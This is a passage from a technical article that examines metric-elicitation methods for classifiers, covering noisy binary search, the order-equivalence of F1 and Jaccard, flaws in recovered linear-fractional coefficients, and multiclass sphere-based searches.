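If the clinic knows that the doctor's metric is linear, it doesn't have to look for her favourite classifier at all. It can test her ratio directly, as the choice between classifiers A and B tested a ratio of nine. If one classifier has ΔTP more true positives than another and ΔTN fewer true negatives, the pair tests the ratio ΔTN/ΔTP. To cut the interval at any angle θ, the clinic needs one pair for which ΔTN/ΔTP equals 1/tan θ. On the artificial population it can always use "flag everybody" as one of the two, and find the other by drawing a line with slope −1/tan θ from that corner to the upper edge. For the doctor with a ratio of nine, the search goes as follows:

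| Ratio tested | TP and TN of the alternative | She prefers | Ratios still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 0.500 | flag everybody | above 1 |
| 2.41 | 0.299 and 0.486 | flag everybody | above 2.41 |
| 5.03 | 0.411 and 0.448 | flag everybody | above 5.03 |
| 10.15 | 0.462 and 0.387 | the alternative | 5.03 to 10.15 |
| 6.74 | 0.437 and 0.426 | flag everybody | 6.74 to 10.15 |

The last range corresponds to angles from 0.098 to 0.147, the same interval that the other search reached with 20 comparisons. Five comparisons is also the minimum that the lower bound allows.

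These pairs are also less sensitive to near ties. If the two matrices are a distance D apart in the plane, and the tested angle differs from the doctor's by Δ, her scores for them differ by D·sin Δ. So she can answer wrongly only when Δ is below roughly ε_Ω/D, with no square root. All the pairs in the table are at least 0.38 apart, so with an ε_Ω of 0.001 her mistakes add less than 0.003 radians to the error. Near the peak of her score, by contrast, neighbouring classifiers score almost the same even when their angles differ noticeably. The advantage depends on ε_Ω staying the same for distant options, but a person may find it harder to weigh a large gain against a large loss than a small gain against a small loss.

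Sampling error and miscalibrated probabilities also matter less, because the doctor's answer constrains her ratio through the figures she sees, whether or not the model estimated η correctly. The clinic only has to find pairs of classifiers with the right exchange rate on its sample, and it can mix classifiers at random if no pair fits exactly. A simulated oracle with a linear metric would give correct answers about the displayed matrices even on the Breast Cancer data, so the failures in the 2019 experiments come from reading the ratio off the best threshold. Hiranandani and colleagues did not test this alternative.

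Using four comparisons per round lets the five-point search handle more kinds of metric. It needs only a single peak, so it also finds the best classifier for an oracle who uses F1, which is 2·TP divided by the sum of ζ and the share of cases flagged. On the artificial population, her favourite is the classifier that a linear metric with a ratio of 1.31 would choose. In the one-comparison search, she would prefer flagging everybody (F1 of 0.67) to flagging nobody (0), and the alternative in the table's second row (0.74) to flagging everybody. The next pair, at a ratio of 1.50, would offer her an alternative with an F1 of 0.50, and she would choose to flag everybody again. The search would then place her ratio between 1.50 and 2.41, which excludes 1.31, although she made no mistakes. A clinic can guard against this by testing the same ratio with pairs from different parts of the edge, because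 an oracle who uses F1 will sometimes answer them differently, while a linear oracle never will.

### Random slips

A tired doctor may press the wrong button even when the two options are far apart, which the noise model rules out. Suppose the doctor with a ratio of nine makes one mistake in the first round of the five-point search, choosing the classifier at 0.785 over the one at 0.393. The search then keeps the interval from 0.393 to 1.178, which doesn't contain her angle, and later rounds can only shrink that interval. Even if she answers everything else correctly, the search ends just above 0.393 and reports a ratio of about 2.3. The one-comparison search is just as vulnerable to a single mistake. If each answer is wrong with probability 10%, all five are right only 59% of the time.

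Computer scientists have studied this problem as noisy binary search. If each answer is wrong with a fixed probability p below one half, independently of the others, the natural target for finding one of n positions is

log₂ n / (1 − H(p))

comparisons, according to *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023). Here H(p) is the entropy of a single slip, −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p), and 1 − H(p) is the information that an unreliable answer still carries. For 32 positions the formula gives about nine comparisons at a slip rate of 10% and 42 at 30%. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) proves that no reliable method can need substantially fewer on average. Independent slips thus multiply the cost but leave the logarithmic growth intact.

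To achieve this, a search must not discard half the interval after one answer. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (2015) describes a scheme by Horstein that starts with a probability distribution over all positions and always asks about its median. Each answer makes one side more probable and the other less, so later answers can correct a slip. The clinic could use this scheme with its one-comparison pairs. Repeating questions also helps. If the clinic asks each of the five questions three times and takes the majority answer, the chance of getting all five right rises from 59% to 87%. But this works only if the slips are independent, and a doctor who remembers her first answer may repeat it.

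People may also become less reliable gradually as two options get closer, instead of being perfect above some gap and unreliable below it. *Function-free Optimization via Comparison Oracles* (2026) distinguishes research that assumes right answers are more likely than wrong ones by a fixed margin from research in which that margin depends on the difference in value. The Bradley–Terry model, which Stanford's course uses for preferences, is of the second kind, because the probability of preferring an option is a logistic function of the difference between the two scores. When the scores are nearly equal, the probability of choosing either option is close to one half.

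With this kind of noise, the number of comparisons needed can grow much faster than logarithmically. *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization* (2012) shows that when comparisons are only probably correct, no method for finding the optimum of a strongly convex function can reduce the expected error faster than one over the square root of the number of comparisons. If the same limit holds along the edge of the feasible set, a search for the doctor's favourite classifier needs a very large number of comparisons. Her loss near the peak grows with the square of the error in the angle, so halving that error means reducing the loss to a quarter, which takes 16 times as many comparisons. With the one-comparison pairs, the difference in score shrinks only in proportion to the error in the angle, so halving the error takes about four times as many. This matches the 1/ε² growth given in Stanford's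 slides for general estimation, which they contrast with the logarithmic count for metric elicitation. According to the slides, the binary search works even when the oracle's responses are probabilistic, but the proof by Hiranandani and colleagues covers only mistakes between nearly equal scores.

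## Linear-fractional metrics such as F1, and what comparisons cannot tell apart

The five-point search also finds the favourite classifier of an oracle who uses F1, but that classifier does not determine her metric. F1 is a linear-fractional metric, which divides one weighted sum of confusion-matrix entries by another. Hiranandani and colleagues extend their method to this family with a second search and some algebra. The extension recovers less than they claim, because different linear-fractional metrics can rank all classifiers in the same order.

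### F1 and Jaccard as ratios

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged cases that are positive, and recall, the share of positive cases that the classifier flags. Write FN for the missed share and FP for the false-alarm share. Then

F1 = TP/(TP + ½·FN + ½·FP).

The F-beta measure replaces the two halves with β²/(1 + β²) for missed cases and 1/(1 + β²) for false alarms, so a missed case costs β² times as much as a false alarm. For F2 the weights are 4/5 and 1/5, as *Foundations of the Theory of Performance-Based Ranking* (2024) lists them. The Jaccard coefficient sets both weights to 1. Since FN = ζ − TP and FP = 1 − ζ − TN, all of these are ratios of linear functions of TP and TN:

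F_β = (1 + β²)·TP/(TP − TN + β²ζ + 1 − ζ),

Jaccard = TP/(1 − TN).

The general form is

φ = (p₁₁·TP + p₀₀·TN + p₀)/(q₁₁·TP + q₀₀·TN + q₀).

Multiplying the top and bottom by the same number changes nothing, so Hiranandani and colleagues need some conventions. They assume that p₁₁ and p₀₀ are not negative and add up to 1, that p₁₁ ≥ q₁₁ and p₀₀ ≥ q₀₀, that p₀ = 0, and that

q₀ = (p₁₁ − q₁₁)·ζ + (p₀₀ − q₀₀)·(1 − ζ).

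These conditions guarantee a score between 0 and 1 that rises with TP and TN. They are easier to read after some rearranging, which turns the metric into

φ = R/(R + E), with R = p₁₁·TP + p₀₀·TN and E = (p₁₁ − q₁₁)·FN + (p₀₀ − q₀₀)·FP.

R adds up the rewards for correct answers, and E adds up the penalties for errors. A perfect classifier scores 1, and a classifier that gets every case wrong scores 0. In *The Tile*, Piérard, Halin and colleagues (2024) study the same family as "ranking scores", with one weight for each of the four outcomes.

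### Why the best classifier is not enough

A linear metric has one exchange rate between true positives and true negatives. With a linear-fractional metric, the rate depends on the score. Among classifiers that score c, one more true positive is worth

(p₁₁ − c·q₁₁)/(p₀₀ − c·q₀₀)

true negatives. For F1 this equals (2 − c)/c, which is 3 at a score of 0.5 and 1.5 at a score of 0.8. The lines of equal score are therefore not parallel. As Piérard and colleagues show, they all meet in one point. For F1 that point is TP = 0, TN = 1, which no classifier can reach.

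The search on the upper edge finds only the exchange rate at the best score. On the artificial population with a = 5, the highest possible F1 is 0.865, where the rate is 1.31. An oracle with a linear metric and a ratio of 1.31 has the same favourite classifier but ranks others differently. For example, the two oracles disagree about a rule that flags everybody and a strict classifier that flags only cases with η(x) of at least 0.95. The strict classifier has a TP of 0.20 and a TN of 0.50. Its F1 is 0.57, so the F1 oracle prefers flagging everybody, which has an F1 of 0.67. The linear oracle prefers the strict classifier, which scores 0.76 on the linear metric, against 0.66 for flagging everybody.

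### Two searches and a grid

To learn about the exchange rate elsewhere, Hiranandani and colleagues also search for the oracle's least favourite classifier. It lies on the lower edge of the feasible set, where a linear-fractional metric has a single minimum. The same search therefore works with the oracle's answers reversed. At a tolerance of 0.05 radians, the two searches together take 40 comparisons.

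Each search returns a tangent line. On the upper edge, write it as m̄₁₁·TP + m̄₀₀·TN = C̄₀, and let τ be the oracle's highest score. The line on which she gives the score τ touches the feasible set at the same point, so the two lines coincide and their coefficients agree up to some factor α:

p₁₁ − τ·q₁₁ = α·m̄₁₁,

p₀₀ − τ·q₀₀ = α·m̄₀₀,

τ·q₀ = α·C̄₀.

Hiranandani and colleagues divide all three equations by α and mark the rescaled coefficients with a prime. If p′₁₁ is known and p′₀₀ = 1 − p′₁₁, the solution is

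q′₁₁ = (p′₁₁ − m̄₁₁)·s, q′₀₀ = (p′₀₀ − m̄₀₀)·s, q′₀ = C̄₀·s,

where s = P/(P + C̄₀ − m̄₁₁ζ − m̄₀₀(1 − ζ)) and P = p′₁₁ζ + p′₀₀(1 − ζ).

This gives a candidate metric φ′ for every value of p′₁₁. The tangent on the lower edge likewise gives another candidate, φ″. Hiranandani and colleagues argue that φ′ and φ″ are constant multiples of each other when p′₁₁ is correct. They therefore try every value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, compute φ′/φ″ on 2,000 confusion matrices from the two edges, and keep the value for which the ratio varies least. This grid search needs no further answers from the oracle.

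If the oracle is known to use some F-beta measure, p₁₁ is 1 and the upper search is enough, even when β is unknown.

### Six test metrics

Hiranandani and colleagues tried the method on F1, on F-beta with β = ½, and on four arbitrary metrics, here called K, L, M and N. For the two F-measures they treated p₁₁ = 1 as known. The coefficients appear in the order p₁₁, p₀₀; q₁₁, q₀₀, q₀. The ratio columns give the mean ratio of recovered to true score along the upper edge, with the standard deviation in brackets.

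| Metric | True coefficients | Ratio, artificial population | Recovered, artificial population | Ratio, MAGIC | Recovered, MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 1, 0; 0.50, −0.50, 0.50 | 0.92 (0.03) | 1, 0; 0.25, −0.75, 0.75 | 0.90 (0.06) | 1, 0; 0.25, −0.75, 0.75 |
| F½ | 1, 0; 0.80, −0.80, 0.50 | 0.94 (0.02) | 1, 0; 0.73, −1.09, 0.68 | 1.06 (0.05) | 1, 0; 0.72, −1.13, 0.57 |
| K | 0.80, 0.20; 0.30, 0.10, 0.30 | 0.90 (0.06) | 0.86, 0.14; −0.13, −0.07, 0.60 | 0.84 (0.09) | 0.23, 0.77; −0.87, 0.66, 0.76 |
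| L | 0.60, 0.40; 0.40, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.82 (0.05) | 0.67, 0.33; −0.07, −0.44, 0.76 | 0.65 (0.05) | 0.16, 0.84; −0.89, 0.25, 0.89 |
| M | 0.40, 0.60; −0.10, −0.20, 0.65 | 0.97 (0.01) | 0.36, 0.64; −0.21, −0.25, 0.73 | 0.79 (0.08) | 0.08, 0.92; −0.75, 0.12, 0.82 |
| N | 0.20, 0.80; −0.40, −0.20, 0.80 | 1.02 (0.006) | 0.12, 0.88; −0.43, 0.00, 0.71 | 1.02 (0.004) | 0.19, 0.81; −0.38, −0.13, 0.70 |

Many recovered coefficients are far from the true ones, and some have the wrong sign. Hiranandani and colleagues nevertheless conclude that each recovered metric is a constant multiple of the true one, because the ratio of the two metrics varies little and their plotted curves have similar shapes. They also report that the true and recovered metrics have the same best classifier in all six cases on the artificial population and in four of six on MAGIC. This agreement is weak evidence because the formulas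 build φ′ from the tangent at the classifier the oracle ranks highest, so φ′ is highest there whatever value of p′₁₁ the grid search picks.

### F1 and Jaccard produce the same answers

The result for F1 looks like a failure, since three of its five coefficients are wrong by 0.25. Rewriting the recovered metric with FN and FP shows what happened:

TP/(0.25·TP − 0.75·TN + 0.75) = TP/(TP + ¾·FN + ¾·FP).

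F1 has an error weight of ½ and Jaccard has a weight of 1, so the recovered metric lies halfway between them. All three rank every pair of classifiers the same way, because each depends only on the number of errors per true positive. In particular,

Jaccard = F1/(2 − F1),

which rises whenever F1 rises. In the screening example, classifier A has an F1 of 0.59 and a Jaccard coefficient of 0.42, while B has 0.49 and 0.32. An oracle who uses F1 and an oracle who uses Jaccard both prefer A, and they will agree on every other question too. No series of comparisons can tell them apart. Both metrics satisfy all the normalising assumptions, so the assumptions do not settle the matter either.

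The same holds for every metric in the family. Choose any number γ below 1 and define φ′ by

1/φ′ = γ + (1 − γ)/φ.

Subtracting 1 from both sides gives 1/φ′ − 1 = (1 − γ)·(1/φ − 1). Since 1/φ − 1 is E/R, the change from φ to φ′ multiplies both error penalties by 1 − γ and leaves the rewards unchanged. This factor is positive, so φ′ rises with φ and the two metrics are order-equivalent. The new metric also satisfies the assumptions, because the change multiplies p₁₁ − q₁₁, p₀₀ − q₀₀ and q₀ by 1 − γ, which preserves the inequalities and the formula for q₀. Starting from F1, γ = −1 gives Jaccard and γ = −0.5 gives the metric in the table. The recovered version of F½ on the artificial population also belongs to F½'s family, with γ ≈ −0.36.

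Piérard, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026), in *The Optimal Ranking Tradeoffs Between Two Ranking Scores in Two-Class Classification*, state the general rule that any transformation (A·φ + B)/(C·φ + D) with AD > BC keeps the ranking. Only the ratios of A, B, C and D matter, so the transformation has three free parameters. Requiring a score of 0 for a classifier that is always wrong and 1 for a perfect one removes two of them, leaving only γ.

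The rule covers some metrics that do not look like members of the family, such as Cohen's kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds chance and can be negative. Piérard and colleagues note that kappa is an increasing function of a ranking score when prevalence is fixed. An oracle who uses kappa therefore gives the same answers as one who uses that score.

Two metrics are order-equivalent only if one is an increasing function of the other. *Accuracy Measures for the Comparison of Classifiers* (2012) correctly applies this test to F1 and Jaccard, but wrongly treats every kind of average of precision and recall as equivalent. Suppose 100 people in a population have cancer. One screening test flags ten people, all with cancer, and another flags 100 people, 50 of them with cancer. The first has a precision of 100% and a recall of 10%, and the second has 50% for both. The second test has the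 higher F1, by 0.50 to 0.18, but the first has the higher arithmetic mean of precision and recall, by 0.55 to 0.50. A single comparison can therefore distinguish an oracle who uses the arithmetic mean from one who uses F1.

### Where the wrong coefficients come from

The method does not recover F1's coefficients because it fixes their scale twice. Search error is not the cause, since the formulas still give 0.25, −0.75 and 0.75 with the exact tangent. The tangent's weights have length one, so after the division by α the sum p′₁₁ + p′₀₀ must equal 1/α. Hiranandani and colleagues set the sum to 1 and say that this only multiplies the metric by a constant. For F1 on the artificial population, 1/α is 1.40. Using p′₁₁ = 1.40 in the formulas would return F1 exactly, whereas p′₁₁ = 1 returns a different member of its family. Comparisons cannot determine α, because every member of the family has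 the same tangent but a different α.

The recovered metric equals 2·F1/(3 − F1), so it is not a constant multiple of F1. Its ratio to F1 rises from two thirds for the worst classifiers to 1 for a perfect one. The ratio varies little in the table because most classifiers on the upper edge have an F1 between about 0.7 and 0.87.

For metrics K to N, the double scaling also undermines the grid search. At the true value of p′₁₁, φ′ and φ″ are both functions of the oracle's metric, but each has its own γ. Their ratio therefore varies from one matrix to the next, and the grid search need not select that value. For K, the true p₁₁ of 0.8 would have given penalties twice as large as K's own, and so the right ranking, but the grid search returned 0.86.

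Choosing the wrong p₁₁ changes the ranking as well as the scale. Two ratios determine the ranking: the reward for a true positive relative to that for a true negative, p₁₁/p₀₀, and the penalty for a missed case relative to that for a false alarm, (p₁₁ − q₁₁)/(p₀₀ − q₀₀). The published coefficients imply these values:

| Metric | Reward ratio: true | Artificial | MAGIC | Penalty ratio: true | Artificial | MAGIC |
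|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 4.0 | 6.1 | 0.30 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 10 |
| L | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.19 | 1.0 | 0.96 | 1.8 |
| M | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 1.0 |
| N | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.61 |

The exchange rate equals the reward ratio at a score of 0 and moves towards the penalty ratio as the score approaches 1. On the artificial population, the penalty ratios are nearly right, so the recovered metrics rank good classifiers well, and most of their ranking errors are among bad ones. On MAGIC, only N is recovered well. At a score of 0, a true positive is worth four true negatives to K's oracle but less than a third of one under the recovered metric.

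The two tangents already determine the ranking, so the grid search is unnecessary. Each tangent is a line of equal score, and all such lines meet at one point, so the point where the tangents cross determines every other line of equal score. For K, they cross at TP = 3 and TN = −12. The crossing point is hard to locate when the tangents are almost parallel. K's exchange rate is 4.9 at its best classifier and 4.1 at its worst, so the tangents' angles differ by only 0.04 radians, less than the tolerance of 0.05. But a metric whose lines of equal score are nearly parallel is also nearly linear, so an error in the crossing point affects few comparisons between good classifiers.

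### What a ranking can and cannot do

A correct ranking is enough to choose a classifier. The classifier with the highest F1 in any shortlist also has the highest Jaccard score, and the same threshold maximizes both metrics on any population.

The scale matters when someone adds or subtracts scores. Suppose two hospitals will share one classifier, chosen by its average score. The first candidate has an F1 of 0.90 at one hospital and 0.30 at the other, while the second has 0.62 at both. The second candidate has the higher average F1, 0.62 against 0.60, but the first has the higher average Jaccard coefficient, 0.50 against 0.45. Differences also depend on the scale. Raising F1 from 0.8 to 0.9 raises Jaccard by 0.15, so a buyer who values the extra running cost at 0.12 points would pay for the improvement under Jaccard but not under F1. To learn which scale an oracle uses, the clinic would have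 to ask her about such totals or trade-offs instead of single confusion matrices.

### Asking about classifiers that are worse than chance

The search on the lower edge also raises a practical problem, because each question asks the oracle to choose between classifiers that do worse than random guessing. For example, if the answers of classifiers A and B from the screening example are reversed, A finds 20 of 100 cancers and raises 810 false alarms, while B finds 10 and raises 720. No clinic would use either. A doctor has no experience of weighing such options, so her answers may not follow the metric by which she judges useful classifiers. *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice* avoids the problem because it elicits only linear metrics, for which the upper edge suffices.

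The clinic could also find a second line of equal score without using classifiers that are worse than chance. On the artificial population, an F1 oracle is indifferent between flagging everybody and a classifier with a threshold of 0.915, since both have an F1 of 0.67. A binary search between the rule that flags nobody and the oracle's favourite classifier finds this threshold, using one comparison each time it halves the range. The line through the two classifiers' confusion matrices crosses the upper tangent at TP = 0, TN = 1, where all of F1's lines of equal score meet. Hiranandani and colleagues did not test this variant.

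## More than two classes

Many classifiers choose between more than two labels, such as cancer, polyp and healthy for a bowel scan. With k classes, the confusion matrix has k rows and k columns, and its entry C_ij is the share of the population that belongs to class i and receives label j. Row i adds up to ζ_i, the prevalence of class i, so the k² − k error shares determine the k correct shares. There are six kinds of error with three classes and 90 with ten.

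With two classes, every error is either a missed case or a false alarm. A cancer labelled as a polyp is both a missed cancer and a false alarm for a polyp. *A Reproducible Optimisation Protocol for Calibrating Prompt-Based Large Language Model Workflows* (2026) therefore recommends a separate penalty for each pair of classes. Its example is software that screens records for a research review. Labelling a relevant record "uncertain" may do less harm than labelling it "exclude", because a person can still check the uncertain records.

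*Multiclass Performance Metric Elicitation* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues, 2019) extends the two-class method to any number of classes. It gives one algorithm for metrics that count only correct answers, with a weight for each of the k classes, and another for metrics with a separate weight for each of the k² − k kinds of error.

### Counting only correct answers

Let d_i be the share of the population that belongs to class i and receives the right label. A diagonal linear metric, named after the matrix diagonal on which these shares lie, is

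φ = a₁·d₁ + a₂·d₂ + … + a_k·d_k,

with weights that are not negative and add up to 1. It treats a cancer labelled as a polyp and a cancer labelled healthy as equally bad. The best classifier gives each case the label with the largest a_i·η_i(x), where η_i(x) is the probability that the case belongs to class i.

If a classifier may use only labels 1 and 2, all other correct shares are zero, so only d₁ and d₂ can vary. The achievable pairs (d₁, d₂) form the same kind of convex shape as the feasible set for two classes. Its upper edge consists of classifiers that choose label 1 when a₁·η₁(x) ≥ a₂·η₂(x), and label 2 otherwise. The five-point search along this edge therefore recovers the ratio a₂/a₁. Repeating it with classes 1 and 3, then 1 and 4, and so on gives all the weights after k − 1 searches. As with two classes, the population must have no gaps or clumps, here in the ratios η_i/η_j.

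Suppose a clinic sees 900 patients, 300 in each class, and every combination of the three probabilities is equally common. The doctor's hidden weights are 0.6 for cancer, 0.3 for polyps and 0.1 for healthy patients. The first search varies a number m between 0 and 1, which is the weight on cancer when the polyp weight is 1 − m. In the first round, she compares these classifiers:

| m | Uses the label "cancer" | Cancers right | Polyps right | Her score, 0.6 × cancers + 0.3 × polyps |
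|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 0 | 300 | 90.0 |
| 0.25 | if cancer is at least three times as likely as a polyp | 131 | 281 | 163.1 |
| 0.5 | if cancer is at least as likely | 225 | 225 | 202.5 |
| 0.75 | if cancer is at least a third as likely | 281 | 131 | 208.1 |
| 1 | always | 300 | 0 | 180.0 |

She prefers the fourth, so the search keeps the range from 0.5 to 1. After seven rounds the range is narrower than 0.01 and its midpoint is 0.668, which gives polyps 0.497 times the weight of cancer. The second search, between cancer and healthy, ends at 0.855, which gives healthy patients 0.169 times the weight of cancer. Scaled to add up to 1, the recovered weights are 0.600 for cancer, 0.298 for polyps and 0.101 for healthy. Each search takes 28 comparisons, so the total is 56.

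If the doctor gave the reference class, cancer, almost no weight, both ratios would be huge and small errors in m would change them a lot. Hiranandani therefore adds a preliminary pass through the classes that finds a reference class with at least half the largest weight. The error in each weight is then at most of order ε + √ε_Ω, as with two classes. Here ε is the tolerance, and the oracle may answer wrongly when two scores differ by less than ε_Ω.

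The restricted classifiers lead to odd comparisons, though. In the first search, every classifier labels all 300 healthy patients as having cancer or a polyp. A doctor with an exactly linear metric can ignore this, since the healthy patients add the same amount to both scores, but a real doctor may find both options unacceptable. The clinic could instead start from a sensible classifier, keep its "healthy" labels fixed and move only the boundary between cancer and polyp. Comparing two such classifiers still tests one ratio of weights. Hiranandani and colleagues did not try this.

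### A cost for every kind of mistake

The diagonal metric is too coarse when some errors on the same class are worse than others. For example, a patient whose cancer is labelled a polyp still gets a colonoscopy, while one whose cancer is labelled healthy goes home. The full linear metric gives each kind of error its own weight. Hiranandani and colleagues write the q = k² − k error shares as a list c and the metric as the weighted sum of its entries. The weights are zero or negative because errors lower the score, and the weight vector a is scaled to have Euclidean length one.

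The search along the edge no longer works, because the edge of this larger feasible set can have flat parts. Suppose the doctor minds only one error, labelling healthy patients as having cancer. Every classifier that never uses the label "cancer" then ties for a perfect score, whatever it does with the other two labels, so no single point is her favourite.

Hiranandani and colleagues avoid the edge and ask only about matrices on a sphere inside the feasible set. The centre o of the sphere is the matrix of a classifier that picks one of the k labels at random for each case, so each entry c_ij at the centre is ζ_i/k. Because a sphere curves everywhere, every linear metric has exactly one best point on it. A linear score rises fastest in the direction of its own weights, so the best point is

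c = o + λ·a,

where λ is the radius. Once the search has found the doctor's favourite matrix on the sphere, subtracting the centre and dividing by λ gives her weights.

### Searching one angle at a time

A point on a sphere in q dimensions has q − 1 angles. The weights follow from them by

a₁ = cos θ₁, a₂ = sin θ₁·cos θ₂, a₃ = sin θ₁·sin θ₂·cos θ₃,

and so on, with the last weight equal to the product of all the sines. Limiting each angle to a suitable quarter-turn keeps every weight at or below zero. The algorithm fixes all angles except the first, finds the best value for that one with the five-point search, and moves on to the next. After the last angle it starts again from the first.

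The algorithm has to repeat the cycle because the best first angle depends on the later ones, which are still wrong when it sets the first. Suppose six kinds of classification error have equal weight and every angle starts in the middle of its range. The first angle is then off by 0.03 radians after the first cycle and by less than 0.0001 after the second. Two cycles are usually enough because errors in the later angles shift the earlier ones only by roughly the square of those errors. If the algorithm worked backwards from the last angle, one cycle would be enough for a linear oracle who makes no mistakes, since the best value of each angle depends only on the angles after it.

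The number of comparisons grows as q·log(1/ε), apart from a factor for the number of cycles, and the error in the list of weights is of order √q·ε if the oracle answers correctly. Hiranandani and colleagues found two cycles sufficient at a tolerance of 0.01. Their formulas then give these counts:

| Classes | Diagonal weights | Comparisons | Error weights | Comparisons | √q·ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
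| 3 | 3 | 56 | 6 | 320 | 0.024 |
| 4 | 4 | 84 | 12 | 704 | 0.035 |
| 10 | 10 | 252 | 90 | 5,696 | 0.095 |

At ten seconds per answer, 56 comparisons take nine minutes, 320 take almost an hour and 5,696 take about 16 hours. The ten-class result is also less precise. If all 90 types of misclassification have equal weight, each weight is 0.105, so an error of 0.01 per weight is almost 10%. With three classes, the same error is about 2.5%.

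Hiranandani notes in his thesis that two comparisons per halving are enough on the sphere, and that the published algorithm uses four only to match the diagonal algorithm. Using two would halve the comparison counts for the full metric. He also states that the growth with q is optimal, which the 2019 paper had only conjectured.

Although the number of comparisons already grows at the optimal rate, it could still be reduced by a constant factor. A clinic that trusts the metric to be linear could test ratios of costs directly. Starting from the centre, one option reduces error s by λ and the other reduces error t by r·λ. The doctor prefers the first if the cost of s is more than r times the cost of t. Finding the error with the highest cost and then comparing every other error with it, using one comparison to halve the range of possible ratios each time, takes 40 comparisons for three classes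 and 712 for ten.

### The size of the sphere

The clinic can find the sphere from its data without asking the doctor. For each kind of error, a program increases that error alone, starting from the centre, until no classifier can achieve the resulting matrix. Hiranandani and colleagues then mark the points at these distances from the centre in both directions, take their convex hull, and find the largest ball around the centre that fits inside it. They prove that the ball's radius is at least 1/k of the largest radius that would fit in the feasible set.

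They write that a sphere exists as long as the class distributions do not overlap completely. This has to hold for every class. If cancers and polyps look identical on the scan, any classifier labels the same proportion of both as healthy. The feasible set then has no thickness in one direction, so it contains no sphere. Because the two error rates are always equal, we cannot learn from comparisons how much worse it is to send home a patient with cancer than one with a polyp.

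Even with perfect data, the sphere is small. Correct and error shares cannot be negative, which limits the radius to

λ ≤ ζ_min/(k·√(k − 1)),

where ζ_min is the prevalence of the rarest class. For equally common classes, this is 0.079 with three classes and 0.0033 with ten. The matrices on the sphere therefore all lie close to random guessing. With three classes, the most accurate classifier on it gets 53% of cases right. With ten it gets 13%, when guessing gets 10%. A rare class shrinks the sphere further, since three classes of which one has a prevalence of 1% allow a radius of at most 0.0024.

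A small radius makes wrong answers more harmful, because the scores of any two matrices in the search differ by at most λ. Hiranandani and colleagues show that the oracle answers correctly as long as the angle is at least √(3·ε_Ω/λ) from its best value. Suppose the doctor may confuse scores that differ by less than 0.001. With three equally common classes, the uncertain zone extends at least 0.20 radians to either side. With ten, it extends at least 0.95 radians, while the whole range of an angle is only 1.57. Her answers would then reveal little about her costs, however many questions the clinic asked. Testing ratios directly takes fewer questions, but her answers are still unreliable if it uses the same small steps from the centre.

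Hiranandani tested the effect of the radius with a simulated oracle and four classes. The oracle's only mistakes came from rounding in computer arithmetic, so he had to shrink the sphere's radius to about 10⁻¹² to see them. At a radius of 2.5 × 10⁻¹², the search recovered 73 of 100 random metrics with no weight off by more than 0.04. At half that radius it recovered 38. With a slightly larger sphere it made no errors. These results agree with the theory, but people's judgements are far less precise than computer arithmetic.

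### Tests on simulated and real data

Hiranandani and colleagues first ran both algorithms on artificial populations with three and four classes, at a tolerance of 0.01. Every weight they report is within 0.01 of the true one, for both the diagonal and the full metric. For example, one run estimated diagonal weights of 0.21, 0.59 and 0.20 as 0.21, 0.60 and 0.20 after 56 comparisons.

The population they describe cannot have produced all of these results. Its class probabilities are η_i(x) = 1/(1 + e^(p_i·x)), with p = 1, 3 and 5 for the three classes and x between −1 and 1. At x = 0 all three equal one half, so they sum to 1.5. Rescaling them to sum to 1 leaves their ratios unchanged, and η₁/η₂ never falls below 0.75. If class 2 has less than three quarters of class 1's weight, the best classifier restricted to these two labels always chooses label 1, so the search cannot distinguish between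 such weights. Four of the eight three-class diagonal metrics in Hiranandani's thesis fall in this range, yet the table shows them recovered almost exactly. The experiments presumably used a somewhat different population.

On real data, they tested only the diagonal algorithm. They used SensIT, which has 78,823 acoustic sensor readings in three classes, and Vehicle, which has 846 cases in four. They split the data as in the two-class tests and estimated the class probabilities with softmax regression, the multiclass form of logistic regression. They tried to recover 100 random metrics. The search did better on the full datasets than on random halves or three-quarters of them. On the full SensIT data, it recovered every weight of every metric to within 0.12.

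This is a loose standard for three weights that add up to 1. Three equal weights could be estimated as 0.21, 0.33 and 0.45, which would make one class count about twice as much as another. Hiranandani and colleagues call error limits of 0.04 to 0.08 "overly tight" because the finite sample restricts the search, as it did with two classes.

They did not repeat the test for the full metric because the questions used to elicit it do not depend on estimated probabilities, as long as the sphere lies inside the feasible set. This removes one source of error from the search, but a test on real data would still have shown how large a sphere fits inside that set.

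### Ratios and other metrics

Both algorithms have versions for linear-fractional metrics such as multiclass forms of F1. As with two classes, these versions need a grid search and a second search that doubles the number of comparisons. Hiranandani again concludes that the recovered metrics are constant multiples of the true ones, but the double scaling that distorted the coefficients for two classes is also present here. In one four-class test, the true numerator weights were 0.32, 0.35, 0.06 and 0.27, and the recovered weights were 0.20, 0.29, 0.19 and 0.32. For classifiers with scores near zero, a correct answer in class 1 should count about five times as much as one in class 3, but the recovered metric counts them almost equally.

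In the diagonal version, the recovered ratios also may not match the exchange rates at the classifier the oracle likes best. The exchange rate of a linear-fractional metric depends on the score, and each search finds the rate at the best score possible with two labels. This score differs between pairs of labels and is usually below the best score with every label allowed. For the full metric, the ratio of recovered to true scores varied by only about 1% in the three-class tests, but this is weak evidence of success because all scores are similar on a small sphere around random guessing.

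Hiranandani and colleagues also suggest the diagonal algorithm for cases where they assume only that the oracle's score rises with each correct share. They say it returns a linear approximation of her metric near her favourite classifier, but it can fail for the same reason. Suppose she multiplies the three correct shares, so that a classifier must do reasonably well on every class. Any classifier that uses only two labels then scores zero, so every comparison in the search is a tie and reveals nothing about her preferences.

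### Adding money and speed

Bhateja and colleagues build on the diagonal algorithm to elicit the weights of attributes such as price and response time. Rewards enter the metric as positive numbers and costs as negative ones, all within known limits. With n weights in total, their algorithm runs n − 1 searches, each comparing class 1 with one other class or attribute.

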